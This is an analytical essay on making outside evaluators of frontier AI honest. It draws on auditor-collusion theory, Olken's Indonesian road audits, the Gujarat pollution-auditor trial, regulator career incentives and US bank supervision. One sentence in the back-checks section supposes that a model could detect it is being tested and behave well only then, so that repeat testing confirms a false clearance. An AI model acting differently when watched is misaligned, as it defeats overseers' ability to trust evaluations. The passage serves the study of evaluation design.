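A regulator can also have someone check the evaluator. In Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model, a company has internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract may include random external audits.

As with the state's reviews of private verifiers, external auditors' checks can make it worthwhile for a tester who would lose $50m if exposed to refuse a $5m offer, provided the auditors check just over one in ten clean reports and miss nothing. At $2m a check, this costs about $0.2m per clean report, much less than the bounty.

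Embedded evaluators resemble internal auditors because they see more than visitors do but work among the people they are checking. Suzuki (2025), in *Collusion, shading, internal and external auditing in the simple hierarchical agency*, weighs the accuracy of internal and external auditors against their cost and how easily they collude. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that when a principal can't commit to auditing in advance, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be completely useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud. They conclude from this that independent external auditors are needed.

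But nobody in frontier AI is certain to be incorruptible. Kofman and Lawarrée's prisoner's dilemma model therefore sets two ordinary supervisors against each other. The developer now has to buy both, so it can offer each only half its stake. In the example, that is $50m of favours, worth $2.5m to each evaluator. Suppose the regulator pays $3m to an evaluator that exposes the other's lie and fines the liar $3m:

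| Choice of one evaluator | It earns this if the other reports the proof | It earns this if the other hides the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Report the proof | $0 | $3m |
| Hide the proof | −$0.5m | $2.5m |

Each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Since both report, the regulator never pays the $3m and pays only for a second evaluation.

To save money, the regulator might send the second evaluator only some of the time and raise the fine to compensate. Kofman and Lawarrée show that this fails if the regulator always or never tells the evaluators who went first. It works if the regulator sometimes tells the second evaluator, and the developer doesn't know when it has. An evaluator that knows it is second also knows that the first one lied, so it can collect the reward by reporting the lie. The developer has already bribed the first evaluator and can't afford a bribe large enough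 to make the second give up that reward.

The scheme assumes that supervisors never make mistakes, but in AI the fine would also fall on an honest team that had missed something. The scheme also requires that evaluators cannot talk to each other, and Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion becomes more likely if the same people deal with each other repeatedly. AI evaluators often know one another. Those at OpenAI also rarely examine the same question, so one evaluator's report would seldom show that another's was false.

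### Roads in Indonesia

If officials can bribe their auditors, more audits may only spread the stolen money among more people. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits still help where such bribery is a real possibility. He studied 608 Indonesian villages where officials were about to build a gravel road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected areas containing 283 of the villages and told those villages, before construction began, that auditors would definitely come and present their findings at a public meeting.

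Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each to measure the sand, rock and gravel. They estimated what the road had really cost and compared this with the village's accounts. On average, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in those certain to have one. If audits had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Comparing only areas with similar characteristics reduced the gap to 4.8 points, which could well be chance. But when Olken included related works such as culverts and retaining walls, the gap was about nine points whether or not the comparison was limited to similar areas.

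The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting, so the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Olken estimated that each audit cost $335 and brought the village a net benefit of about $245.

Villages whose paperwork the auditors scored higher also had less money missing, which suggests that the auditors weren't completely corrupt. They reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts, and rarely proved theft. This may be why almost a fifth of the money still disappeared.

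Some of the corruption may have moved to where the auditors weren't looking. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, against an average of 30% for all households. Olken considers this suggestive but not conclusive, since officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

Olken also gave villagers anonymous comment forms, which seemed to reduce the missing money only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government handed them out, the comments were more favourable. Apollo's interviews with pre-approved employees at OpenAI have a similar weakness.

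The experiment didn't test bounties, and it covered only one round of projects. Olken warns that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors they had dealt with before, and suggests rotating them. Only a few evaluators and developers work at the frontier, so they will deal with one another repeatedly even if evaluators are rotated.

### Favours instead of bribes

A developer is unlikely to bribe an evaluator with cash. Laffont and Tirole thought that bribes were uncommon among American regulators too, and that the hope of a later job with the regulated firm was a more pervasive influence. They quote a former assistant secretary of defense's warning that an officer who was too firm with contractors might damage his chances of a second career. They also mention the influence of friendships and of firms refraining from criticising an agency in public.

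All of these exist in AI, where developers recruit from the same small pool as evaluators and can also offer future contracts and continued access. Neither side has to propose a bargain, because an evaluator can guess which reports the developer will like, and the developer can reward them later without mentioning the reason.

This makes the five-cent figure look optimistic. Access might be worth $10m to an evaluator and cost the developer only $1m in staff time. A job offer costs the developer very little if it needed to hire someone with those skills anyway. Favours like these are worth more to the evaluator than they cost the developer, so a $5m bounty wouldn't outweigh them. A law that guaranteed access would work better than a larger bounty, because developers could no longer offer access as a favour. Limiting evaluators' freedom to take jobs at companies they have evaluated would help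 too, but it would discourage people from becoming evaluators when there are already too few.

A confidentiality clause can openly keep an evaluator quiet. An evaluator that must get approval before publishing, as OpenAI's older contracts required, has agreed in advance to let the developer block its findings. Such a clause can legitimately protect trade secrets, so signing one needn't be corrupt, but the public may learn as little as if they had colluded. A bounty for reporting to the regulator would be useless to an evaluator that the developer could sue for claiming it, so the law would have to override these clauses for such reports.

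Tirole's solution also depends on proof, and evaluators often have only a judgement. Rewarding them for alarming judgements would lead them to make such judgements about every developer. Antoine Faure-Grimaud, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied this kind of "soft" information, which can't be proved, in 2003. They showed that a supervisor can still be useful if it knows less than the agent, because the two then find it harder to agree on a side contract. In their model, the principal can do just as well by contracting only with the supervisor and letting it contract with the agent. For AI, this might mean paying an evaluator according to how a model turned out, but it may not be possible to observe that.

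It is also unclear who would pay for disclosure. No arrangement made in 2026 is known to pay an evaluator more for a damaging finding. Hinton and others signed an open letter opposing any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings, which would rule out even a bounty from a regulator.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases of financial misconduct. If California funded bounties from its $1m fines in the same way, it could offer at most $300,000, far below the $5m in the example. The EU could afford much more, since a fine of 3% of a $50bn turnover is $1.5bn. Donors could also promise to replace any income that an evaluator lost by publishing a critical report, but they can't replace access to an unreleased model.

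## What happened when auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common pool?

Most of the favours that could soften an evaluator's report are possible because the developer chooses its evaluator and can reward it later. An obvious remedy is to have someone else choose and pay the evaluator. The best evidence that this works comes from Gujarat, the Indian state that also hosted the trial of extra inspections. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how the state's industrial plants got their pollution auditors and measured the results over two years.

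### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff had to visit in three different seasons, measure pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney, and send the results to the state's pollution control board.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the board could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably took only some of the measurements or none.

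The board gave the reports only a cursory review, and manufacturers went to court to have the audits abolished because nobody used them. According to a 2016 Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, the High Court ruled against the manufacturers in 2010 and told the board to use the data.

The reports also looked suspicious. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), and that 73% fell in the narrow range between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When independent engineers measured particulates at the same plants without warning, they found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

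If plants were cleaning up only as much as the law requires, the engineers would also have found readings clustered just below the limit, and they did not. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have polluted less on those days. This could explain part of the gap between the auditors' and engineers' readings, but not why auditors also reported fewer very clean plants. An auditor who wants to avoid the cost of measuring can write down a figure just under the limit whether the plant is clean or dirty.

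### The trial and its results

The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly chose 233 for a new system. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't replace it.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
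- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically ten days later and without warning. The colleges didn't compete with the auditors, because they audited a different class of plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was unchanged.

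Near the end of the trial, the colleges also measured a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. This allowed the researchers to compare reports with independent measurements in both groups:

| | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
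| Particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Auditors wrongly cleared about five readings in every 100 under the new system, down from about 29 under the old one. They still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit, so the reform didn't end false reporting.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. That is a large reduction, but plants averaged 191 against a limit of 30, so a typical plant would still be far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

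The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth of plants and mostly from water pollution. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the board saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. With accurate reports, the worst polluters risked these penalties, but the rest had little reason to change. Under the 2026 agreements, a developer can release a model despite a bad report, so more honest evaluators may not make its models any safer.

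The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the size of the fall in false reports. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The researchers had reason to believe those readings, because the plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also bad.

The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution but not the cost of running it. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does.

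### Which of the changes mattered?

Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the difference between the two groups is good evidence that the package worked. They introduced the changes together, so the trial doesn't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

The better reports in the new system seem to have come from the audit firms' incentives rather than from better auditors. Of the 34 firms working in the second year, 15 audited plants in both systems at the same time. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. The same comparison using the gap between reports and back-checks is less certain because the sample is much smaller. Larger firms also employed several teams and may have sent different people to each system.

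This also suggests that higher pay didn't make the auditors honest by making them better off, since the same audit firms kept filing false reports on their other plants. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher than the old price, but the researchers estimated that honest work cost about 26,000 more in travel and laboratory charges. An auditor could have earned the most by taking the new fee and still inventing the readings, so although the higher fee made honest work affordable, auditors needed another reason to do it.

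Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell season by season as the plants became cleaner, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, just as the accuracy payments began. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers also redrew the auditor assignments at the start of that year and more firms took part.

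The evidence on back-checks is weaker still. Firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too. The trial provides no separate evidence on random assignment or the central pool.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would be weak without the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with occasional back-checks. If the pool paid well but nobody checked the audits, auditors could skip the work and keep the money or share it with the plant. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, they couldn't afford to do the work.

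### What Gujarat did next

A separate report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), urged the board to assign auditors at random every year, fix their pay and hire outside experts for back-checks. 3ie reports that the board approved changes in 2012 and that the board's revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study. The new guidelines require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

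The board may not have adopted the whole package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it acted on two recommendations, random allocation and a predetermined fee. Without back-checks, auditors could again save money by inventing readings. The trial's measurements end in 2011, so they can't show how well the board's own version has worked. The researchers also warned that the effects might fade over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

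India's national government adopted part of the idea in August 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the new rules provide for registering environmental auditors and assigning them at random, and says that success will depend partly on funding and on the auditors' capacity and independence. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules are unclear about who has authority over what, which could undermine the auditors' credibility.

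### Random assignment needs evaluators who can replace one another

In the first year of the trial, 42 firms audited the 473 plants, and more firms wanted to join the new system than were needed. The board had certified them all to take the same measurements, so any of them could do the job.

AI has far fewer evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that only a few hundred people outside the companies work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. They also have different specialities. Apollo specialises in deception, SecureBio in biological risks and Transluce in what happens inside models, so a random draw among the three would often send the wrong experts. It would be better to draw only from evaluators qualified in the subject being tested, but if only one is qualified, both it and the developer know it will be assigned every time.

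Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund for independent verification organisations. They would use rotation or competitive selection among qualified evaluators instead of a lottery. A committee would make the assignments under published rules and consider the quality of each evaluator's past work. Evaluators would then have a reason to please the committee, which is an improvement if the committee rewards accuracy.

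A developer could challenge an assignment only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. This exception is necessary because an evaluator may have ties to a rival, but it has to be narrow, because a developer that could get two of three qualified evaluators excluded would in effect choose the third.

Frequent reassignment would also be expensive. In the earlier example of a $1m audit with $0.5m of learning costs in the first year, a new evaluator every year would bring the cost to $1.5m a year, while a three-year assignment would average $1.17m. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn. A longer assignment wouldn't give the developer power over its evaluator as long as the developer couldn't end it early, though their staff could become friends over three years.

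Assignment also has to be compulsory, because a frontier developer that lets evaluators in voluntarily can refuse one it dislikes. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they didn't submit an audit, and even so, about 30% filed none in a typical year. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risks from 2028. A bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months. Laws like these remove the option of going without an auditor, which is necessary before anyone else can choose the auditor for a developer.

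### Pooled fees need someone to run the pool

In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the law would make AI companies pay an evaluation fee into a fund, based on their size and how much work their systems take to evaluate. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund. A separate public body would approve the fund's budget, and an independent audit of its accounts would be published every year.

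The money would pay for evaluations, public reporting, training, shared methods and administration. Part of it would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that spending.

The closest models are American. Since 1992 drug companies have had to pay fees towards the government's review of their medicines, and public companies must pay for the board that inspects their auditors. Meta voluntarily put $130m into a trust to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about what users can post. Meta doesn't control the trust, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

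The amounts needed for AI are small. If the developers had combined revenue of $200bn, a levy of 0.05% would raise $100m. That would cover the $80m estimated earlier for inspecting forty releases a year and leave $20m for everything else. Setting the right fee for each job would be harder. Gujarat's researchers could look up the price of a laboratory test, but no one knows what a thorough evaluation of a frontier model should cost. If the fee is too low, evaluators will cut corners as the old auditors did.

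Kalkar and colleagues would solve this by inviting bids and comparing prices only among evaluators whose plans were good enough. They would pay for completed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable verdict or for finding more failures. Gujarat's second-year scheme went further by rewarding accuracy, but that required a reliable second measurement.

A pool also does less for evaluators such as METR, which take no fees but need access, so the law would have to guarantee access too. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an arbitrator and let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

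Brundage and colleagues are less sure that a levy is the answer. They list several alternatives to payment by the developer: insurers, funds run by regulators, large customers in sensitive sectors, an industry levy, or a mixture. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, and that even a small levy could greatly expand the supply of auditors. But they don't recommend any model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work and it is unclear which would suit AI. Several coauthors work for evaluators that would probably receive money from a levy, so their caution isn't self-serving.

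The Gujarat trial supports the view that developers shouldn't choose and pay their auditors, but it compared only one alternative with an unusually bad system. METR and Apollo do real tests, so a reform that stopped auditors from inventing results would do less to improve their work. It would probably do more in a commercial market where many firms compete to certify models at the lowest price.

### Back-checks need a second measurement

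Back-checks worked in Gujarat because the colleges could cheaply repeat the auditors' measurements, using the same methods at the same places. AI tests are easier to repeat in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test a month later, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day. The second team can also cheaply reread a sample of the first team's transcripts.

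However, Brundage and colleagues report that many evaluations use unpublished questions or particular software settings, and that small differences in how or when a team runs a test can change the result substantially. Evaluators would have to record these details before a back-check could be used to tell dishonesty from a difference in method.

When there are few evaluations, there are also few back-checks. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, 27 audit firms made about 490 visits to plants in the new system. A 20% back-check rate therefore gave each firm three or four back-checks a year, each covering up to nine pollutants. If five evaluators shared forty frontier releases, the same rate would give each evaluator fewer than two back-checks.

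Suppose one evaluator in ten is lenient. A second evaluator disagrees with a lenient one 60% of the time, and with an honest one 30% of the time because the tests are unreliable. After one disagreement, the chance that the first evaluator is lenient is only about 18%. Cutting its pay on that evidence would usually punish an honest evaluator. Until tests are more reliable, it would be fairer to treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate than to base pay on it.

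The cost of back-checking wouldn't be a serious obstacle for tests that a computer can run. If repeating a test cost half as much as the original, back-checking eight of the forty releases would add $8m to the $80m bill. A week of staff interviews would be much harder to repeat, because the staff would already know the questions and what their colleagues had said.

Back-checks also need people who are not competitors, friends or future colleagues of the first team. The engineering colleges supplied them in Gujarat, but frontier AI has no obvious equivalent outside government.

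A perfect match between two teams' results shows only that their tests agree. If a model detects that it is being tested both times and behaves well only then, the back-check will confirm a false clearance. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced and measuring the pollution itself, but for some of the gravest AI risks there may be nothing equivalent to measure.

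## Are government inspectors better judges than private ones?

A government laboratory could supply the back-checks that frontier AI lacks, and it wouldn't depend on developers for fees. But public inspectors have careers to protect, and wrongly clearing a drug damages a career more than wrongly blocking one. The victims of a wrongly cleared drug can sue and testify, while the people a blocked drug would have helped rarely know it.

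### One rule, two thresholds

Suppose blocking a safe product does society 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 4. If the probability of danger is p, releasing the product does 4p units of harm on average and blocking it does 1 − p. Releasing is better when p is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. In general, the threshold is the harm from blocking a safe product divided by the sum of both harms.

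An inspector may use other costs. If a false clearance would hurt the inspector's career 19 times as much as a false alarm, the inspector's threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. This table shows the total cost of releasing or blocking 100 products at three levels of risk:

| Chance that each product is dangerous | Cost to society of releasing | Cost to society of blocking | Cost to the inspector of releasing | Cost to the inspector of blocking |
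|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 98 | 38 | 98 |
| 10% | 40 | 90 | 190 | 90 |
| 40% | 160 | 60 | 760 | 60 |

The inspector makes the right choice for the safest and the most dangerous products. But when the risk is 10%, the inspector blocks all 100 products, and society loses 90 instead of 40.

Drug approval is the standard example. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that this law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving their quality. Drug innovation was also slowing in Britain, though less sharply, so the law probably explains only part of the fall.

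*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives an example of each error, approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist suggested that it had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. A critic of the FDA estimated that its delay in approving one heart drug had caused over 10,000 deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting knew of no rigorous study that confirmed this. Researchers can identify Vioxx users from prescription records, but they cannot identify the people a delayed drug would have saved.

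A cautious agency can also ask for more evidence instead of saying no. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that watches trial results arrive and decides when to approve a drug. In that model, the regulator eventually approves every good drug, though sometimes late. But a developer may have replaced a frontier AI model by the time a year-long review ends. The developer would then lose nearly all the model's value, though the public would lose less if a better model had already arrived.

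Drug regulators can be too lenient as well as too strict. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the standard of proof that minimises the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. In the working-paper version, the chance that minimised expected harm was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and was treated as having no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%. These results depend on how one measures the harm of a disease, but they suggest that a single pass mark for every AI hazard would also be too strict for some hazards and too lenient for others.

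### Firms decide what the regulator sees

A regulator's errors also depend on which products firms submit, and when. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run trials that the regulator also sees, submit the product, or abandon it. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm does.

Suppose half of all firms privately expect their product's quality to be 43 out of 100, the other half expect 29, and the regulator requires 44. With suitable numbers in the model, one successful trial raises these estimates to 50 and 37.5. The regulator sees the success but not the firm's private estimate. Better products succeed more often, so it estimates the average quality of products with one success at 45 and approves them all, although two in five are below its standard. A second success would raise the estimate for a weaker product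 to just above 44, but its maker already has approval and so has no reason to risk another trial.

Carpenter and Ting conclude that a regulator can deter the worst submissions but often can't screen out products just below its standard. They predict that after short testing, large firms, for which trials are cheap, will more often get bad products through. The regulator is more suspicious of a small firm that submits early, because it looks as if it is avoiding the cost of another trial. After long testing, small firms will more often get bad products through, because a small firm that has kept paying for expensive trials looks confident in its product. The FDA's approvals over 25 years were consistent with these predictions, although the evidence is a statistical comparison, not an experiment.

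Frontier developers are large, can afford many tests and often give outsiders only a short time with a model. They therefore resemble the large firms whose bad products pass after short testing. A public tester could require a second round of testing when a model barely passes the first.

### Officials who want a quiet life

Career concerns can also make officials too lenient. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled a regulator who wants to make good decisions but also wants future employers and colleagues to think well of her. The firm knows whether a tough decision was a mistake, and it threatens to publicise any such mistake but keep quiet if she is generous.

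For example, suppose half of regulators are skilled and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and read it correctly 60% of the time. If all of them follow the evidence, outsiders put the chance that a regulator is skilled at 50% after a generous decision, 60% after a tough decision that proves right, and 20% after a tough decision that proves wrong. A skilled regulator who is tough can expect an average of 56%, so toughness improves her reputation. A weak one can expect only 44%, so generosity is better for her reputation even when the evidence favors a tough decision.

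Weak regulators can't always be generous, because outsiders would then take any tough decision as proof of skill, and they would want to be tough too. In equilibrium, weak regulators who care enough about their reputations are tough in only some of the cases that call for it.

Leaver expects shorter terms of office to make this worse, because an official who will soon need another job cares more about their reputation. In Leaver's formula, at 10% interest, reputation counts about 3.0 times as much as the decision itself for someone with a two-year term, 1.3 times for a five-year term and 0.5 times for a ten-year term. The theory that firms buy officials' favour predicts the opposite, because longer terms give firms more time to build corrupt relationships.

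Leaver tested the two theories on the commissions that set electricity prices in American states, using data on 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. When a utility's costs fall, the commission can review its prices, which the utility would rather avoid. Raising commissioners' terms from five years to six was associated with an increase of about six percentage points in the chance of a review. The increase was 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. This fits Leaver's theory and contradicts the capture theory.

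Longer terms may also have helped because experienced commissioners are better at reviews. Leaver argues against this because reviews dropped immediately in states that shortened their terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience. The records didn't consistently show whether the utility or the commission had asked for a review, so she also checked prices, which were lower where terms were longer.

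She put the saving from one extra year at about $20 per household per year, assuming a household uses about 30,800 kWh of electricity a year. The average American home bought roughly 9,500 kWh in 1990, which would make the saving about $6.

Canice Prendergast argued in 2007 that governments should sometimes deliberately hire biased officials. It is hard to measure how diligently an official investigates, so it helps to hire people who care about the outcome. A police officer who dislikes criminals may work harder to catch them, and a social worker who sides with clients may work harder to help them. The officer's decisions will also be biased towards severity, and the social worker's towards leniency. Prendergast also warned that such jobs may attract people with the opposite bias as well as those with the bias the government wants.

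### Two supervisors, the same banks

Neither theory settles whether real inspectors are too lenient. US bank supervision is one of the few settings where two public inspectors judge the same cases. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied these rotations from 1996 to 2010. The schedule determined which supervisor came next, so there was no reason to expect banks to be consistently in worse shape when federal supervisors arrived.

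Each examination ends in a rating from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. The gap was largest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital, with no sign of slower lending. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners arrived, so the real difference in strictness may be larger than the difference in ratings.

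Stricter supervisors aren't necessarily more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues offer some evidence that the state supervisors were too soft. Bank failures were more common in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. Banks with a one-standard-deviation larger past gap between their federal and state ratings were also 40% more likely to later become "problem banks". But a problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, so a strict federal examiner may contribute to both the gap and the later problem rating. Agarwal and colleagues caution against interpreting these patterns as causal.

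The reasons for the leniency matter for AI:

- **The local economy.** When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider. State supervisors seem to have worried about local jobs and lending, and went easiest on banks in the periods when strictness was probably most useful.
- **Skills and training.** States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.
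- **Later jobs.** States whose examiners often moved into finance were stricter, not softer. This is some comfort to anyone worried about AI testers who later join developers, though it may only show that good examiners get more job offers.
- **Fees.** State supervisors charge banks in proportion to their size, while the two federal agencies charge nothing for these examinations. The states were also more lenient with larger banks. That is what one would expect if fees buy leniency, but larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand.

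Banks can choose between public supervisors too. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to another federal supervisor in 2007 after its existing ones questioned its property valuations and one type of risky loan. A public inspector can still lose firms to a more lenient one if the firms are free to switch.

Rotation also weakened supervision overall. Before it began, many banks faced both supervisors at every examination. Once the two took turns, ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme, and banks reported fewer bad loans. If national AI institutes divided the testing of new models among themselves and accepted one another's results, a strict institute could lose influence in the same way.

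Some of the car-testing evidence favours state-run stations. The bank study compares one public inspector with another, so it can't show that public inspectors are better than private ones. It indicates that a public inspector's strictness depends on who is harmed by it and whether the inspector answers to them.

### What this predicts for public AI testers

The three main public testers differ in their powers and in who would object to a false alarm:

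| Tester | Can it insist on testing? | Can it stop a release? | Who would complain about a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | The developer, and ministers seeking AI investment |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No | No | The developer, and officials worried about Chinese competition |
| EU AI Office | Yes, under the AI Act | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model | The developer, and European businesses that would get the model late |

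None of the government AI institutes approves models before release as the FDA approves drugs. If the British or American institute misses a danger, the developer still made the decision to release the model and will probably get most of the blame.

False alarms are also much easier to see in AI than in medicine, because a developer has lawyers, a press office and access to ministers, and its customers may already be waiting for the model. But few people would trace a biological attack to a test that an institute ran two years earlier.

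This can reverse the inspector's bias. If the career penalty for a false clearance is 19 but there is only a 5% chance that anyone traces it to the inspector, the expected penalty is 0.95. If the penalty for a false alarm is still 1, the inspector's threshold rises from 5% to 51%. An inspector who would be far too cautious about drugs could be just as honest about AI models and still be far too lenient.

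Political pressure could move the threshold again. In 2025 most of the pressure was to release models. When the American institute took its current name that June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that standards imposed in the name of national security would no longer limit innovators. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 produced a visible victim of too little caution, and by September Anthropic's chief executive and more than 100 researchers were calling for stronger outside evaluation. If, after more such incidents, a false clearance had a 50% chance of being traced, the inspector's threshold would fall to about 10%.

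The institutes' powers have changed less than the mood. The White House Accord gave CAISI no new powers. In Europe, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, which gives developers a stronger reason to contest its findings. The AI Office will therefore face stronger complaints about false alarms just as its decisions begin to have consequences.

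The bank evidence suggests that a developer's home government will feel the most pressure to be lenient, because it gains the most jobs, tax revenue and strategic advantage from the company. By that reasoning, Britain's institute should find it easier than CAISI to criticise an American model, since fewer British jobs are at stake. But the institute needs the developer's invitation to test a model, and British ministers want American AI companies to open offices in London. The EU has weaker ties to the leading developers and can insist on access, so it has the best chance of filling the role that federal supervisors have in banking, if it can hire enough experts.

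Leaver's remedies would be fairly cheap. Governments could give testers longer contracts, publish good decisions as well as mistakes, and help groups with interests opposed to the developer's, such as insurers or potential victims, to challenge a decision to clear a model. Longer contracts conflict with the case for rotating auditors to prevent collusion. A compromise would be to give testers secure jobs for ten years but move them between developers every two or three.

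Prendergast's argument suggests separating the people who test models from those who decide whether to release them. Public institutes can attract people who fear catastrophic risks, and that fear is useful in a tester who has to spend weeks looking for a rare failure. But the same person might block too many safe models if they also made the decision. Another official could weigh the tester's evidence against the harm from delay, using a threshold that Parliament or Congress had set in advance. That official would still need enough expertise to judge the evidence, and the tester would need the right to publish it if the official ignored it.

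## Should developers be rewarded for reporting their own failures?

A developer's own engineers see far more of its failures than even a well-staffed public tester would, so the cheapest way to learn about a failure is for the developer to report it. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied how large a reward self-reporting requires and why the wrong reward can leave everyone knowing less.

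### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to Becker's model of fines and detection. Suppose a regulator catches 20% of violations and fines the firm $100m for each one it catches. The expected fine for a violation is then $20m. If the regulator lowers the fine to $19.9m for firms that confess before they are caught, a firm that has already broken the rule will confess. A firm still deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay almost the same as before, so deterrence barely changes.

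Kaplow and Shavell point out two gains from charging lower fines to firms that confess. The regulator no longer has to find those firms, and the firms replace the risk of a $100m fine with a certain fine of $19.9m. The regulator still has to pursue firms that don't confess, because if the chance of getting caught fell to 10%, the expected fine for hiding a failure would be only $10m and nobody would confess for $19.9m.

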